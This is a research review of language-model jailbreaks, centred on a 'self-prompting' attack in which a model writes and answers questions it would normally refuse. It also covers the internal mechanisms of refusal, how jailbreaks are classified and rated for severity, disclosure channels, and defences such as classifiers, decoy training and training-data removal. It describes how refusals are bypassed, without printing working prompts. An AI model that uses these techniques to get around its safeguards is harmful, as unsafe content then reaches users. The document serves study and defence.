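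$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0, so the eleven kinds of refusal do not share one direction. Yet strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to a style or subject.

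The safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. When the researchers removed one of them, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A component shared by these directions could therefore explain why refusal can fail across many harmful topics while a model still declines some requests for other reasons.

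Other researchers have traced safety behaviour to relatively few components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites work that attributes it to 50 attention heads in Llama models, and other work that attributes over 90 per cent of the effect to 5 per cent of neurons. But the 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that finding a local mechanism for refusal doesn't show that a model's safety as a whole is an added filter.

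Different attacks may also work through different mechanisms. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the internal activity that seven families of jailbreak produce in Llama 3.1, and the families fell in different regions. The researchers note that such plots can't show whether a common safety direction exists. The plots are still a reason not to assume that self-prompting works like an attack researchers have already studied.

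### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening either can make a model decline a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects.

Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". When they strengthened the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to flip to "Certainly", as if the model now treated the request as harmful. When they strengthened the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No". A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the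 refusal direction may be a shallow signal that mostly produces refusal words.

Their summary also reports that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This would suit an untargeted attack, because the model would recognise fraud and self-harm in partly different ways but refuse both through much the same signal.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals in two small open models under three known attacks. One attack weakened only the refusal signal, another weakened only the harm signal, and the third weakened both. Under all three, the harm signal came back (less strongly under the third) while the model was writing its answer, but the model kept writing.

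Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several models, and it could tell harmful from harmless text in progress with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. To reach this accuracy, they had to insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, because readings from ordinary tokens were less accurate. The models seem to make little use of this information about harmfulness during normal writing.

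Reblitz-Richardson's experiments suggest why a model's knowledge of right and wrong may not help much against these attacks. In OLMo 3, moral judgements drew on a broad set of moral features that formed early in training. Refusal, which developers added later, responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what drove it lay outside the moral features. The result may not generalise to other models, since refusal in Llama drew on broader moral content.

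A model can also form a refusal signal that never reaches the output. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that an internal pattern linked to a compliant persona can block the signal late in the computation. When they removed that pattern in Llama 3.1, refusal returned to 96.8 per cent, almost its normal level. However, while the pattern was active, more than half of the model's outputs were incoherent, unlike the fluent answers in the self-prompting study.

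These findings suggest a simple explanation for why a model can label its own question as one to refuse and then answer it. The model may recognise the harm and label the question accordingly, but its refusal signal may be too weak at that moment to stop it answering. If this is right, the model should have a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal when it answers a question it has labelled this way.

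The labels in self-prompting, which the prompt itself requests, can't alone confirm that the model recognised the harm internally. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) records whether a model's answer acknowledges harm, but explicitly does not infer internal recognition from that.

### Does the "whole guardrail" fail?

Guo and colleagues describe earlier attacks as aimed at particular parts of a model's safeguards, and suggest that their own attack, self-prompting, may compromise the entire structure. The best argument for this is that one unchanged prompt drew unsafe answers on many subjects. When they named a subject that had rarely come up, they got more unsafe answers about it in all three cases they tried. A shared cause is likely, because it would be an odd coincidence for one prompt to fit a separate gap for each topic.

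A single prompt can bypass refusal on many topics without weakening refusal in general. If the prompt works because the form of the task is unfamiliar, the model may still refuse ordinary requests on all the same topics as firmly as before. Guo and colleagues didn't test such requests while their prompt was in place.

The results also vary too much for the safeguard to have failed completely. When the topic was fixed, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote relatively few unsafe answers on it. o1 and o3 mostly resisted, and a few attempts on even the most vulnerable models produced no unsafe answer that counted.

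A company's safeguards include more than the model's own refusals. Llama Guard 4, the classifier that judged the answers in the self-prompting study, is also a filter that Meta publishes openly for developers to use. The study counted an answer as unsafe only if this classifier flagged it, so the same classifier would have caught every one of those answers if it had checked them before they reached a user. The headline figures therefore can't be evidence that classifiers fail, although a filter that reads a whole reply at once might do worse, and an attacker could adapt to it.

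In a more independent comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave a Gemma model 500 tokens of harmful text to continue, on four sets of requests. The model refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time on each set, while Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier, flagged 91 to 95 per cent of the same texts.

The evidence supports the claim that, in several leading models of mid-2025, trained refusal usually failed in one unusual kind of task, on most of the subjects that came up or that the researchers named. This is narrower than the claim about the entire guardrail.

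### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A tester could distinguish between the explanations without producing anything harmful. They would first train a capable open model to refuse questions on ten harmless subjects, such as chess, cookery and the colour purple. They would then independently vary whether the user or the model writes the question and whether the request is plain or part of an absorbing formal task. To keep the content similar, the user would ask questions that the model had written earlier.

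| Set-up | If the formal task is the cause | If writing the question is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| User's question, plain request | Refuses | Refuses |
| User's question, formal task | Answers | Refuses |
| Model's question, plain request | Refuses | Answers |
| Model's question, formal task | Answers | Answers |

The middle two rows show whether either cause is enough on its own. If the model answered only in the last set-up, both causes would be necessary.

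One more comparison would test the role of the first few words. The model would write its questions in one reply, then answer each at the start of a new one. If refusal returned, that would mean it depends on where in the reply the answer comes.

To test for a shared signal, the tester would look at which subjects refusal fails on together. Suppose refusal fails in 90 per cent of attempts on chess and 90 per cent on cookery. If one signal controls both, the failures could always coincide, and the model would refuse on both subjects in 10 per cent of attempts. If the failures are independent, it would refuse on both in only 1 per cent. A refusal at the start of a reply would also make failures coincide, so the tester would keep the separate replies for this part.

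Finally, the tester would measure the harm and refusal signals as the model writes. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would support the explanation that the model recognises harm but answers anyway. The tester could then strengthen the refusal signal to see whether refusals return on all ten subjects or only some. Chua and colleagues partly tested this explanation by training models to link the two signals, which cut the average success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters. But their training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the link may not account for the whole reduction.

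Most of the research on internal signals uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which often can't prompt themselves. DeepSeek V3 would be a better choice, because its weights are public and it followed the instructions consistently in the original study.

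## How jailbreaks are classified, rated and reported

Researchers usually classify jailbreaks by how they work, while companies and governments rate them by how much harm they could do. Neither method gives much weight to whether the attacker had a specific request in mind, so self-prompting is hard to classify or rate.

### Taxonomies of attacks

Hong and colleagues, whose review appeared in October 2025, first classify jailbreaks by the attacker's access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies, while a white-box attacker can also inspect the model's parameters. Hong and colleagues then sort black-box attacks by method: rewriting the prompt, searching automatically for one that works, having another model write it, spreading the attack over several turns, or exploiting a known weakness in the model. An attack can have more than one label.

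None of these labels shows whether the attacker started with a request. Hong and colleagues define rewriting as a change that preserves the prompt's malicious intent, so there must already be a request to rewrite, and each of their experiments uses a fixed list of harmful requests. Self-prompting would count as a single-turn black-box attack, and probably as one that exploits a weakness, since overreliance on instructions is among the weaknesses listed.

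A September 2026 review by Mia, Wu and colleagues covers 116 attacks and 63 defences, with a focus on agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and keep a memory. It also divides attacks by access, then sorts the black-box ones by the part of the agent they go through: the user's input, planning, tools, memory or other agents. The review distinguishes an attack's route from its "objective", but "objective" here means a type of outcome, such as bypassing a safety policy or stealing data. An attacker who wants one particular scam email and one who wants any prohibited text have the same objective in this sense.

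Agents also complicate the definition of untargeted success, U(M(x)) = 1, because it covers only the model's output. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use can be unsafe even when a filter has made its final answer safe. If the developer also prohibits those actions, U would have to cover the full record of what the agent did.

In February 2026 the benchmarking consortium MLCommons (2026) proposed a taxonomy of single-turn attacks based on how they manipulate the model. Each attack must go into exactly one category, which makes labelling more consistent than it would be with overlapping categories. But an untargeted attack would share a category with any objective-specific attack that manipulates the model in the same way.

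Sorting jailbreaks by technique makes sense for defenders, because attacks that work alike may have a common fix. It is less useful for comparing success rates, because it groups attacks whose success is measured differently. Researchers could solve this by adding a separate label for the attacker's goal: one request, one topic, or any prohibited content. This would be easy in Hong and colleagues' system, which already allows several labels.

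### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing a working exploit for a security flaw | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
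| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow |

A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unblocks what Anthropic calls "an entire class of harmful behaviors".

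The safety margin complicates untargeted tests. If "prohibited" includes everything the classifiers are set to block, an attack can succeed by producing an answer that the developer considers probably harmless. Testers should therefore decide in advance whether such answers count as successes.

The word "universal" has no agreed meaning. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it describes a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, so breadth within one domain is enough. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies applies it to jailbreaks that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. A single toxic remark doesn't qualify, and the information the model gives has to be accurate. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on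 many different requests, even in unrelated domains.

| Definition | Breadth | Must it last through long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many harmful behaviours, possibly all in one domain | No such condition |
| Davies | Not specified | Yes |
| CNAS | Many requests, possibly in unrelated domains | No, CNAS rates this separately |

Suppose a trick makes the publisher's chatbot name the murderer in any of its crime novels, but does not work on its romances or unpublished manuscripts. The trick could be universal in Anthropic's sense if crime novels count as a class. CNAS would put it on the second step of a three-step scale, which runs from a single prompt to many prompts in one domain to many prompts in several domains. To meet Davies's definition, it would also have to keep working long enough for a reader to extract, say, a complete plot, chapter by chapter.

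These differences affect how to read safety claims. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours, then extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak kept working through long tasks but unblocked only a few kinds of behaviour.

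Self-prompting doesn't clearly meet any of the three definitions. CNAS's definition requires a prompt that can be added to other requests. Guo and colleagues got answers on many topics, but they had no requests to add their prompt to. Davies describes a long process, whereas their prompt produced ten answers in one reply. Anthropic's definition fits most closely because it concerns the range of behaviours unblocked, however the attacker phrases the prompt.

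Covering many topics may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a technique could work on dozens of lightly protected topics and fail on the few that developers protect most. Davies reports that the institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological misuse its developer had specifically guarded against, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

### The Fable 5 episode

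In June 2026, a major commercial model went offline because of a dispute over how severe one jailbreak was. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies reportedly jailbroke the model too, and that the US Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

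On 12 June, the department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In its statement that day, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that this standard for a recall would essentially stop the release of new frontier models if applied to everyone. The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still in dispute.

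Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor and had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

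The comparison with other models is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right about the severity, because by then the new classifier was blocking the technique.

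### If only the model's refusal fails

Another dispute that month was over whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken at all. Soon after the model's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions on subjects including chemistry, explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models. Separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous uses, so getting past a refusal does not disable them.

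Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The older model that handles blocked requests may have written the outputs that weren't from Fable 5.

Anthropic's narrower use of "jailbreak" is reasonable for judging danger, since a user gets nothing from an answer that a classifier blocks. But Anthropic also counts the model's training to decline dangerous requests among its safeguards. If an attack overcomes that training and the prohibited answer reaches the user, it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if no classifier was designed to stop that answer. Reporting which safeguards failed and whether prohibited content reached the user would be clearer than arguing over what to call the attack.

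Under the standard Anthropic applied to Fable 5, a self-prompting attack would count as a jailbreak of a complete system only if the unsafe answers also got past the system's classifiers and gave real help with something dangerous.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the episode, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

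A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain (c):** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
- **Breadth (b):** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization (w):** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
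- **Discoverability (d):** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The rater adds up the scores and converts the sum into a level, unless the capability gain is zero. If L is the rule that converts a sum into a level, then

$$\text{initial level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ L(c+b+w+d) & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

Raters can raise the initial level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can't lower it.

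Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, it would have given attackers a large advantage. Finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it, so the rating is CJS-0.

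Weaker models also affect what counts as already available. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a prohibited response to 44 per cent of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16 per cent. A violation rate alone doesn't establish that the open model's answers are useful, but if many of them are, jailbreaking a closed model for the same answers would add little capability.

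### A self-prompting result on the scale

This example applies one reading of the draft scale to an invented result, and Anthropic might rate it differently. Suppose a self-prompting attack makes a model write 200 questions and answers about hacking, covering 15 kinds of attack. The prompt is already public and works on the first try, but all the answers are at the level of an introductory textbook.

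| Axis | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because textbooks and weaker models provide the same information |
| Breadth | Would be high if 15 kinds of attack count as distinct tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Mixed, because the prompt is easy to use but general answers leave most of the work to the attacker |
| Discoverability | Would get the full score |
| Level | CJS-0 |

The scoring stops at the first row, so the attack gets the lowest level no matter how many subjects it covers. This seems right for a scale meant to measure real-world danger, but a CJS-0 rating doesn't measure how thoroughly the model's refusal failed. A developer trying to improve refusal training might consider an attack with that rating important.

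The cut-off also makes the rating sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose a second rater thinks a few of the answers would save a competent attacker some time, and gives capability gain the lowest score above zero. The other three axes now count in full, and they could add a lot for a public technique that covers many tasks. Two raters who nearly agree about how useful the answers are could therefore assign quite different levels. This risk is greatest for broad, public techniques with little capability gain, and untargeted attacks are likely to fit that description.

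Now suppose one of the 200 answers describes a serious flaw in widely used software that no other tool can find. Capability gain is above zero, but Anthropic would reduce the score if only an expert could pick out the good answer from the other 199. A rater could still raise the final level because of that one output, even if the technique was unreliable. This is probably the most important case to check for in an untargeted attack, and average success rates would not reveal it.

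Most of what models wrote in the self-prompting study would not get a rating, because the scale covers only cyber harms. Much of the non-violent crime that dominated the answers, such as theft and drug offences, does not involve computers. Anthropic also excludes fraud and scams without a technical element from the scope of its cyber classifiers. Self-prompting results about self-harm or weapons would need a different scale.

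### Other ways to rate severity

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, for use by the US government. Unlike the CJS scale, they cover harms of every kind. They overlap with Anthropic's axes only in part:

| CNAS axis | What it describes | Nearest axis on the CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, many in a domain, or many across several domains | Breadth |
| Depth | One turn, several turns, or long tasks carried out by an agent | None |
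| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

CNAS does not combine the axes into a score, and no axis overrides the others. The invented hacking result would rate high on diffusion and low on unlocks. It would get the lowest rating for depth because it takes one turn. Its universality rating would depend on whether a prompt without a request can be universal. Separate ratings preserve more information than a single level, but officials must decide how serious the combination is.

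CNAS wants the government's response to match a jailbreak's severity. The options range from asking for a patch to restricting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. A single severity score would make it easier to set thresholds for these responses in advance, but officials might trust it too much.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a newer rating system. It is in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual standard for software flaws. The proposed system rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

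Oathout and colleagues recommend giving each individual finding two scores, one for what the user asked for and one for what the model provided, and using both to decide how serious the finding is. In self-prompting, the user's request is always the same, so the first score would have to rate the question that the model wrote.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Publishing a working prompt lets others check the result, but also lets anyone use the prompt before developers have fixed the problem. Guo and colleagues sent theirs to the developers first and planned to hold back their code for a time. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) similarly recommend keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

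They describe the options for reporting a jailbreak in August 2026 as follows:

| Developer | Where to report | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Programmes that pay for reports | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | An open programme on the reporting platform HackerOne | No payment |
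| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | One serious report received only an automatic reply |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Excludes them from its reporting of security flaws |

Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 suspension, since its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

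They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate the severity of flaws in their own products. The CJS draft partly addresses this for cyber jailbreaks by making the criteria public, but Anthropic still does the grading.

Both critics are involved in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper sent the unanswered report to SpaceXAI. But their claims about confidentiality are easy to check, because the critics quote the programmes' terms. Their explanation that companies may ignore reports for fear of legal liability is more speculative.

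Google considers reporting programmes the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right about different fixes, since blocking one known prompt is easier than blocking all its variants. In either case, a company needs to receive a first example before it can start working on a fix.

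Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre.

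CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide what to make public. The government has more power than an independent body to get a problem fixed. But after the Fable 5 suspension, a company might hesitate to report a flaw to officials who could take its model offline.

Current reporting channels suit untargeted attacks especially badly because developers organise them by type of harm. A self-prompting result mostly about fraud and theft falls outside both the weapons programmes and Anthropic's cyber programme. Self-prompting also worked on models from several companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement with one developer may not be free to warn the others.

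## Defences, what they cover and what they cost

Self-prompting is harder to detect from the prompt than an ordinary jailbreak, because the prompt doesn't mention a forbidden subject. It is easier to detect from the reply, which may contain ten prohibited questions with their answers. Self-prompting therefore weakens defences that look for harm in the user's request much more than defences that check the reply or limit the model's knowledge.

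### Filtering prompts and answers

An input filter can easily block a known prompt, but a filter that looks for dangerous subjects will miss a new variant, because the variant doesn't mention any. Suppose the publisher's chatbot filters out readers' questions about the endings of novels. If a reader asks it to write and answer some questions that it would normally decline, the request passes the filter because it doesn't mention a novel.

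The publisher could instead train the filter to recognise this kind of request in any wording. The filter would probably also block reasonable questions from some readers who just want to know what the chatbot won't discuss.

An output filter has an advantage because it checks the reply, which contains the harmful text itself. Guo and colleagues saw websites remove complete responses within seconds. They took this as a sign that output filtering works, and named DeepSeek and OpenAI as companies that may use it.

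How well such a filter protects users depends on what it does after it detects something. Suppose a reply contains m unsafe answers, and the filter recognises each one with probability q, independently of the others. With q at 90 per cent and nine unsafe answers, about GPT-4.1's average in a successful attempt, three designs give very different results:

| What the filter does | Chance that at least one unsafe answer gets through | With q = 90% and m = 9 |
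|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the answers it recognises | 1 − q^m | 61% |
| Stops the reply at the first answer it recognises | 1 − q | 10% |
| Waits for the whole reply and withholds all of it if it recognises any unsafe answer | (1 − q)^m | One in a billion |

The last figure is far too optimistic, because a filter that misses one vague answer about fraud will probably miss the next one too. But the third design always does at least as well as the second, and the second at least as well as the first, however the errors are related. A self-prompted reply usually contains many unsafe answers, so it is easier to catch if the developer withholds the whole reply. But every user then has to wait for the complete reply before seeing any of it.

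### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Checking every exchange with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together needed 50% more compute than Anthropic's earlier pair of separate classifiers. In January 2026 they described a two-stage arrangement that uses less.

The first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. At each token t it computes

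$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where a_t is a list of numbers that the model has already computed, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training uses scores averaged over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not make a harmless exchange look dangerous.

When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system passes it to the second stage rather than refusing, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language model that reads both sides of the conversation.

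An intermediate version of the system, with an ordinary classifier as its first stage, shows where the savings come from. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and passed on about a tenth of exchanges. Compared with running the second classifier on everything, the cost was

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounted for about three-quarters of what remained. The probe removes most of that cost because it reuses the model's own computations.

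Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1 per cent extra computation, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.05 per cent, down from 0.38 per cent.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system and made 198,000 attempts to break it. They were looking for one technique that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No technique worked on all eight. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a technique that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

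The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. In tests of the earlier design, 695,000 attempts had turned up 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average. If weaknesses turn up at random, the chance of finding no more than one would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

An equally weak system would therefore have done this well about one time in eight. A classifier that sees the prompt can recognise a disguised answer more easily, which is a good technical reason to expect an improvement, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish one.

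### Subjects the classifiers don't cover

The January 2026 classifiers were built for a few kinds of catastrophic harm. Cunningham and colleagues trained their exchange classifiers on examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all eight test questions were about the same subjects. The models in the self-prompting study wrote mostly about non-violent crime, which the classifiers were not built to detect.

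Suppose that 5 per cent of self-prompted unsafe answers concern such weapons, and that a classifier recognises all of them and withholds any reply that contains one. Of replies with nine unsafe answers, 63 per cent would contain none about weapons, so the classifier would let them through. It would withhold the other 37 per cent, including any answers about fraud, but only because those replies also contained an answer about weapons. If an attacker confined the prompt to fraud, the classifier would not block any of the replies.

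Anthropic has since added classifiers for cybersecurity and a broader range of biology to Fable 5, but fraud without a technical element is still outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. Where no classifier covers a subject, defence depends on the model's trained refusal and later monitoring. A self-prompting result on such a subject therefore doesn't show how well the classifiers perform on weapons, and the 1,700 hours of testing didn't measure defences against fraud.

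Developers have good reasons to concentrate on a few subjects, because some harms are much worse than others and every added classifier blocks some harmless requests. If a developer ran a separate classifier for each of Llama Guard 4's 14 topics, and each wrongly blocked a different 0.05 per cent of traffic, they would block 0.7 per cent in total. That is nearly twice the first generation's 0.38 per cent, which Cunningham and colleagues considered a limit on its practical use. The real total could be higher, because harmless questions about money, sex or medicine are far more common than those about nerve agents.

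### Training the model to fail less often, or less usefully

A developer can also train a model on questions the model generates itself, rewarding it for refusing those it had previously answered. Guo and colleagues doubt that this could cover every harmful behaviour, because there are so many.

In the Purple Problem, training a model on examples of attacks did not stop adapted attacks. Park and colleagues' repair of Llama 3.1 made the model refuse more harmless requests. A developer who trains on self-prompting data should therefore test the model on new variants, on topics left out of the training data, and on harmless requests of a similar form.

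Two papers posted in November 2026 try other approaches. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, assume that some attacks will succeed and try to make the resulting answers useless. They wrote decoy answers, or "honeypots", that sound harmful but contain no workable instructions. Training discourages both decoys and truly harmful answers, but adds a term that ranks the decoy as the lesser failure:

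$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_{\text{decoy}}) - s(y_{\text{harmful}}) - m\,]\big)$$

Here s is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of an answer, m is the margin by which the decoy should be more likely, and β controls how strongly training enforces the ranking.

Simko and colleagues added this method to two existing defences on two models with 8 billion parameters, and tested each combination against two kinds of attack. The attack success rate, averaged over four judges, fell in seven of the eight settings and rose from 47 to 55 per cent in the other. Across all eight, it fell by an average of about 12 percentage points. Human raters also found one model's remaining failures less usable. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with the other.

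This defence could make an untargeted test misleading. A combination of standard judges flagged 91 per cent of the decoys and 93 per cent of truly harmful answers as harmful, although people rated the decoys much less usable (1.50 against 3.38). A model that responded to self-prompting with ten decoys could get the worst possible score while giving the attacker almost nothing.

Dang and colleagues leave the model's parameters alone and intervene while it writes. Their defence, TERM, monitors attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It measures how evenly the model spreads these weights over K earlier tokens:

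$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

H is 0 if all the attention weight is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. TERM compares H during the answer with its value while the model processed the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than it was during the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal activity.

Averaged over seven kinds of attack and two sets of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the results were:

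| Model | Attacks stopped without TERM | Attacks stopped with TERM | Harmless requests refused without TERM | Harmless requests refused with TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

Few defences reduce both harmful answers and false refusals. This one needs the comparison with the prompt to do both. Without that comparison, the defended Llama model refused 78 per cent of the harmless requests.

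The gains were smaller on some other models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of attacks stopped rose only from 66.7 to 68.4 per cent. Dang and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat TERM to future work, but attacks tailored to the defences broke those in the Purple Problem. Neither paper tests self-prompting, and both use much smaller models than those on which self-prompting works best.

### Removing dangerous material from training

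Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Every jailbreak then yields less, whether the attacker or the model writes the question. This defence matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs such a model can leave out the classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The previous model, K3, had offered little resistance to misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers got its help with offensive hacking and that its safeguards did not block them. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on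 Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

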